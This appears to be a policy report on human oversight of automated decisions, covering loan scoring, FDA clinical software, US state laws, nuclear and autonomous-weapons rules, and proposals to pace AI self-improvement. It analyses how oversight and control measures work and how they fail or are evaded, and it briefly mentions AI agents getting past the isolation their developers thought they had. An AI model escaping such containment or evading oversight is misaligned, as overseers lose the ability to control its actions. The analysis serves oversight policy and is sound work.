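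Article 14 was due to apply to credit scoring from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation came into force on 27 July. The duties for the group of high-risk uses that includes credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Those for some other systems start in 2028. In the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national enforcement bodies.

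The same amendments weakened a duty that matters for reviewers. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding. So until the end of 2027, the lender's main concern is Article 22.

### Advice that a doctor can check

In the United States, software that helps diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, and its developer may then need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from three weeks earlier, explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The guidance isn't binding, but developers have good reason to follow it.

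The software has to meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single blood test. It must support a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. The professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software. For this last criterion, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm and on what data. It also recommends telling the professional what is unknown about the patient, such as a missing test result.

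Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the FDA thinks doctors are unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The agency adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules on software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but the rules apply in full if the same software predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. Software can also suggest a course of care for chronic back pain without being subject to those rules, but not for acute back pain after an accident.

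The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA used to include the limit on urgent decisions in its third criterion as well. Removing it from that criterion changed little in practice, and the agency still hasn't defined "time critical".

Under this rule, the intensive-care software that only displayed two patients' chances of dying within two days would probably be a device, because the doctor has to choose between the patients quickly. Software that recommends an antibiotic may fall outside the device rules. Software that only reports can therefore face stricter regulation than software that recommends. This makes sense if the danger comes from advice nobody can check, which matters more here than whether the software names an option.

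Classifying software as a device doesn't ban it. Where doctors have no time to check the software's advice, regulators can demand evidence about the software itself, which is a better response to urgency than adding a reviewer who has thirty seconds.

The FDA's approach has two weaknesses. A doctor who reads that the software was right 90% of the time in testing knows roughly how far to trust it, but can't tell whether it is wrong about a particular patient. The rule also depends on how urgent each decision is, and a reviewer can run out of time even when no single decision is urgent. The clerk has 200 files to review in an eight-hour day, or 2.4 minutes each. If reading a file properly takes ten minutes, the clerk can read at most 48. Loans are seldom urgent, so a similar rule for lenders would probably accept the clerk's review, provided the screen explained each score.

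### Colorado and California

In 2024 Colorado passed a law covering AI systems that made important decisions about people or were a "substantial factor" in making them. The law will never take effect because, according to Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start.

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about a loan, a job, housing, insurance or another listed subject. The output must be more than a negligible factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people or recommending an option. The law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a court challenge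 by the AI company xAI could delay it.

Colorado's law covers the lender, and would do so even if the clerk read every file in full. Its threshold is much lower than the one in the SCHUFA judgment. Suppose a score supplies 10% of an applicant's points, the clerk's own assessment supplies the rest, and the score changes the result for one applicant in 25. This would probably count as material influence under Colorado's law, but it would be hard to say that the score played a determining role, as the SCHUFA judgment requires.

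Colorado's requirements are also lighter. Europe prohibits the automated decision unless an exception applies, while Colorado allows it if the lender tells applicants about the technology. After a refusal, the lender has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant can then ask for a human to reconsider it, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The clerk couldn't reconsider the decision. Under Colorado's definition of meaningful human review, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, training, and enough information to understand the output. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output".

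California applies a similar standard much earlier, to decide whether its rules apply at all. Its privacy regulations cover technology only if it replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. Under the definition quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, technology substantially replaces human decision-making if a business uses its output to decide "without human involvement". A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that the regulator narrowed its definition of the technology after Governor Gavin Newsom urged caution.

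Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to Mayer Brown (2026). From then on, they must notify people before using it, handle opt-out requests, and give access to information about how they used it.

Under California's rules, a clerk who confirms scores without analysing them doesn't count as involved in the decision, so the lender must comply. If the clerk started to study each file, the lender would no longer have to comply, even if every decision stayed the same. The same change would not affect whether Colorado's law applied. California's privacy law also exempts much of the financial data that federal law protects, so California's rules probably matter more to employers than to lenders.

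### What a regulator would have to prove

These laws rely on three kinds of test: who signed the decision, how much weight the software's output carried, and whether the person could check that output. Some rules also require the person to have checked it.

| What makes it a human decision | Where it appears | Is the clerk's approval enough? | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person signed it | SCHUFA's failed defence | Yes | Any system with a signature attached |
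| The output didn't weigh too much | The SCHUFA judgment, Colorado | No | Influence that doesn't take the form of a score |
| The person could have checked | The FDA's exemption, Article 14 | Yes, with enough information and training | Reviewers who never check |
| The person did check | California, Colorado's reviews after a refusal | No | Reviewers who check and still miss the error |

A signature is appealing as evidence largely because it is easy to prove, but for the same reason it is worth little. It is harder to prove how much weight the clerk gave the software's output. The obvious evidence, how often the clerk agrees with the software, can mislead. Suppose the software is right about 990 of 1,000 applicants. A careful clerk who catches six of the ten mistakes and makes none of their own agrees with it 99.4% of the time, while a clerk who never looks agrees 100% of the time. These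 rates are so close that a regulator could easily mistake one clerk for the other.

Comparing applicants just below and just above the cut-off provides better evidence. Someone who scores 598 is hardly different from someone who scores 602. If 3% of applicants just below the cut-off get loans and 96% of those just above it do, the score determines the outcome, at least for people near the line. The regulator can work this out from the lender's ordinary records without interviewing anyone.

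A lender could avoid leaving such evidence by replacing the score with a paragraph about each applicant, written by a language model. Colorado exempts tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. A paragraph that mentioned a missed payment but left out a recent pay rise might sway the clerk as much as a score would. The exemption shouldn't cover a summary that amounts to a recommendation, but proving that a summary is one would mean comparing many summaries with the original files.

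An inspector would look at reviewers' screens, training and workload to find out whether they could have checked the scores. The workload of 200 files at 2.4 minutes each might be enough to settle that. The inspector could also plant wrong scores to see whether reviewers did check. A reviewer who catches 60% of wrong scores would miss ten in a row only about once in 10,000 tries, so ten planted scores would be enough to expose a reviewer who never looks.

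Colorado's lenders must keep records for three years that show they followed the law. The statute's examples include version numbers, logs of software changes and documents about fixes, but not how long reviewers spent on a file or how often they overruled a score. The attorney general, who alone can enforce these duties, can write rules that set out "objective indicators" of material influence. But the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee, which is too little staff time to test many reviewers.

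All of these tests concern who decides, so they do little about a score that helps cause the outcome it predicts. In the earlier lending example, the interest rates based on the model's forecasts raised defaults until the forecasts came true. A clerk who checked the forecasts against the lender's records would find them accurate. Colorado law lets applicants correct false facts about themselves but expressly doesn't require lenders to correct predictions or scores. This right doesn't help a borrower whose information is accurate but who would have repaid at a lower rate.

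### The case against oversight duties

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies therefore legitimise faulty systems. An agency that might have hesitated to adopt a dubious algorithm can reassure itself that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Green has continued to criticise reviewers' working conditions. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes the remark that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases.

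Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan.

One reply is that reviewing complaints is very different from approving a queue of decisions. Suppose the lender refuses 60 of its 200 daily applicants and one in ten of those asks for a human review. A reviewer would then have six cases a day and 80 minutes for each. Applicants can also supply facts the software never had, which gives the reviewer something to check the score against. Green's evidence about overloaded overseers is much less damaging to a right to request review. However, the right helps only people who use it, and many wrongly refused applicants will assume the computer was correct.

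Another reply is that without the duty, the lender would probably keep the scores and dismiss the clerk. This is true, but it doesn't address the objection that the clerk's presence makes the scores look safer than they are.

How far Green is right about a particular law depends on what the organisation gains from having a reviewer. California exempts a system from its rules on automated decisions if humans are sufficiently involved. In American medicine, software can be exempt from the device rules if a doctor can check its advice, so the FDA may never examine its accuracy. These exemptions give organisations a reason to provide the least review that qualifies. The AI Act gives them less reason, because they must manage risks and meet accuracy standards as well as comply with Article 14. In Colorado, the lender gains nothing by adding a clerk, because the law applies either way.

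Lawmakers could keep these exemptions and still address much of Green's objection by requiring organisations to show that their reviewers catch errors. A lender that wanted its clerk to count as a reviewer would have to test the clerk with planted errors and submit the results. A clerk who missed ten out of ten would not count.

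## Proposals to keep AI out of action

Governments, researchers and AI companies have proposed keeping AI out of some decisions altogether, because some errors can't be undone. A lender can tolerate a clerk who misses some errors, since a wrongly refused applicant can try another bank. An error that starts a nuclear war can't be reversed, and an error by an AI system that builds its own successor may not be reversible either.

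### The decision to launch

The narrowest proposals cover a single decision, the use of nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over that decision, according to the White House (2024). A month later Congress included a related policy in Section 1638 of its annual defence act (reproduced in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws). *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped to draft the section, explains that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the final authorisation.

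In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further and approved a categorical ban in its draft of the next defence act. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text came largely from two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. By 15 October the full House had passed its version of the act, but only the committee had approved the Senate's version (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The two chambers could still drop the ban when they agree on a single text.

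UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has the broadest wording. It also quotes the American-Chinese statement and a similar one by France and the United Kingdom.

| | What people must control | Force |
|---|---|---|
| **US and China, 2024** | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | A statement by two leaders |
| **US defence act for 2025** | "execution of decisions by the President" | A statement of policy |
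| **Senate committee, 2026** | Any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | A ban, if it becomes law |
| **France and the UK** | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | National policy |
| **UN General Assembly, 2025** | All "command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons" | Not binding |

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*), including all four governments whose promises the resolution quotes. This may be partly because China and the United States had promised only to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, while the resolution covers the whole system around that decision.

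None of these texts includes a way for outsiders to detect a breach. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether an officer or a program interpreted the radar data. The General Assembly asked nuclear states only to publish their policies and to report on them voluntarily, "without prejudice to national security". An American ban would be somewhat easier to enforce, since Congress can question officials and read secret documents. For the other proposals, the best evidence would probably come from spies or defectors.

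### Weapons that choose their own targets

For other weapons, the main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition. A commander who studies a single tank for an hour before firing has exercised judgment, but so has one who picks a valley and releases a drone to hunt tanks there until nightfall. The directive leaves the Pentagon to decide whether the second commander has exercised enough.

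The Senate committee's draft would forbid lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The draft repeats the vague phrase, but its requirements for a system also include human supervision, a way to stop it, and records of how it selected targets. Reed and Coons's bill, introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, also calls for a way to deactivate any system that behaves in unintended or illegal ways. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it wasn't trying to keep AI off the battlefield.

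Investigators could check the required records, and the House draft would set up a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's testing office would have to confirm that the systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The draft added no stronger requirements for human control of autonomous weapons, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

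States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. The talks work by consensus, so any state can block a result, and they had produced no binding rules by the end of 2025. According to the peace research institute SIPRI, diplomats have paid more attention to military AI in general since 2023. In December 2025 United Nations members voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, for a resolution that does little more than arrange further informal exchanges. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it.

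AI companies can also set limits in their contracts. In early 2026 Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to rule out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use them for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then cut ties with Anthropic and designated it a supply chain risk, and President Trump told civilian agencies to stop using its products. A company's limits therefore last only as long as its customers accept them, and customers can buy from a competitor. The limits are also hard to enforce. A company can read the logs if the model runs on its own servers, but on a classified network it mostly has to trust the customer.

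Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would turn similar limits into law. It would bar AI from launching nuclear weapons, conducting surveillance in the United States without a legal basis specific to the target, or using lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment.

### Who supplies the warning?

Most of these rules govern the decision to use force but allow AI to supply the warning or the target. The distinction between making the decision and informing it matters most for nuclear weapons, where a president may have only minutes to respond.

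Suppose early-warning software never misses a real attack but gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, about 99 alarms in 100 are false. A president who sees only the alarm has very little evidence on which to base a launch decision, even with full control over the launch. If a second sensor is just as reliable and makes its mistakes independently, the chance that an attack is real rises from about 1% when one alarm sounds to about 99% when both do. But if one AI model interprets the data from both sensors, it may make the same mistake twice, and the second alarm would then add little evidence.

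In 1980, American computers showed some 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Officers recognized the false alarm because other warning systems showed nothing. A rule that kept the sources of warning independent might prevent more accidental wars than a rule about who decides to launch. Of the statements in the table, only the French and British one and the UN resolution extend to the warning stage. The General Assembly also explicitly warned that AI could distort the information leaders rely on and shorten the time they have to decide.

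Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill in June to keep AI out of choosing targets for nuclear weapons, but the Senate committee left that ban out of its draft. For conventional weapons, a rule requiring a human decision would have allowed the strike on the school in Minab if, as the Pentagon says, commanders decide on every strike. The draft's requirement to keep records of target selection would at least help investigators establish how the school got onto the target list.

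### Limits on agents in general

Some researchers propose a limit for all AI. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argue that the risks to people grow as people give up more control. They rank systems by autonomy, from models that have no influence on what a program does next to models that write and run new code without human constraints. They would rule out only the highest level. They cite the 1980 false alarm as a reason to keep people involved, though it is an equally good reason to keep a second set of sensors.

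The proposal has no legal force, and developers have already come close to building fully autonomous agents. Coding agents routinely write and run new programs, so whether they count as fully autonomous depends on the constraints placed on them. An inspector would have to check an agent's permissions, and even those can be misleading, as OpenAI found with agents it thought it had isolated.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues care more about what gets built first. In their 2025 paper on superintelligent agents, they urged developers and policymakers to favour a predictor without goals, the design that LawZero is now working on. Researchers could use it to help find out whether a safe agent can be built, and the proposal would eventually allow advanced agents if the research showed they were safe. Detecting a breach would be difficult because a predictor and an agent can run on the same chips and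 give the same answers, so inspectors would need access to the training process.

The broadest proposal is from Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who called on nations on 30 November 2026 to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check on them, and the public must be able to trust that AI is a force for good. Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and has promised details of new standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami.

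The principle's effect depends on what "control" means. If it means only that people can step in, the principle allows the hospital software that transfers a patient at 2:15 unless a sleeping doctor cancels the order. If it means that people must approve each action, the principle would ban every spam filter. Burnham's guardrails suggest the weaker meaning, so a compact based on them would mostly govern how people supervise systems that act. It could still be useful because it would include incident reports and outside checks, the two measures most likely to reveal a breach. But the quality of the checks depends on the science behind them. Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace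 human control, calls for global action* (2026).

### AI that builds its successor

Burnham was most worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, had raised the same subject in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Fortune called the wording careful and slightly vague. *Pacing the Frontier* asks for the means to slow down in case people later decide that they need to, but it sets no limit on development.

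Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an actual limit on the day Burnham spoke. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts, including risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators inside each company who have roughly the same access as employees. Under the part on self-improvement, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. No bill contains this waiting period yet, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

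Unlike the weapons rules, this limit applies to advice as well as action. A researcher who asked the new model how to train the next one would break it, even if the researcher then typed in the code by hand. This stops people from getting around the limit by having the model advise while a human acts, but it also makes breaches harder to spot, because a question about training looks much like any other question in a chat window. Evaluators inside the company could compare the new model's logs with the research that came out, though someone determined to cheat could avoid this check by using a private account.

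The wait also has no effect on a model that assesses its successor. If a company uses an old model to check whether a new one is safe, and both learned from similar data, the old model may have the same blind spots as the new one. Amodei's outside tests would help, provided the testers don't rely on the same model.

A 90-day wait would set the company back by less than 90 days, because it can keep using its previous model. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the company does in 90 days what it could have done in 45, so it falls 45 days behind. A 14-day wait would set it back a week. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the 90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months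 and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are the middle values of very wide ranges.

Lifland calls it generous to assume the wait would cover every improvement. A company could release ten small upgrades, none "significantly" better than the last. Lifland's group prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is easier to measure than capability, and would pause that research as soon as possible while negotiating with China. The mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes the 14-day wait more harshly in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing it to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

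### What the limits would cost

Keeping AI out of action means losing some of its benefits. If the 45-day delay also postponed a medical discovery that would save 1,000 lives a day, 45,000 people would die who could have been saved. But with about eight billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about six in a million. That is a small reduction, but the delay would achieve it only if people used the time to make AI safer. Under Amodei's proposal, doctors could use the new model during the wait, so fewer lives would be lost.

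Human approval can also make a defence too slow to work. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, detected 15 kilometres away, arrives in 50 seconds. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve each interception, approving five takes all 50 seconds. Defending computer networks involves the same problem. Burnham said that the speed and nature of a recent attack on Britain's work and pensions department suggested that the attackers had used AI. If an intruder doubles the number of infected machines every minute, one infected machine becomes 32 during a five-minute wait for approval.

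A good rule could let software disconnect a computer or shoot down a missile over the sea without approval, because the first is easy to undo and the second endangers few people. People would still make the decision to attack. Directive 3000.09 already treats some defensive weapons more leniently. Supporters say that critics exaggerate the reach of the American bills. One told Responsible Statecraft that it was "misleading" to claim the proposed legislation would prohibit the military's use of AI.

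Rivals may not follow the rules. American diplomats opposed the UN resolution on military AI as a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. AI companies face the same competitive pressure. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that slowing down alone would put any laboratory at too great a disadvantage.

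This objection is weak for nuclear launches. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike gains little by letting software fire back a few minutes sooner, so it can leave the decision to humans whatever its rivals do. The objection is much stronger for AI research, where a few months might matter. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei answers that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would require a deal with China.

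Finally, a rule that requires a human decision may produce little more than a signature, which hides the software's part in the decision, as the clerk's approval of loan scores did. Supporters can answer that they are asking for more than a signature. The Senate draft's repository would collect near misses, such as the false report about the Chinese ship, and its records would show what the software had recommended. Neither would show whether an officer had checked the recommendation, so the Pentagon would also need to measure how long approvals take and test officers by planting some false targets in the queue.
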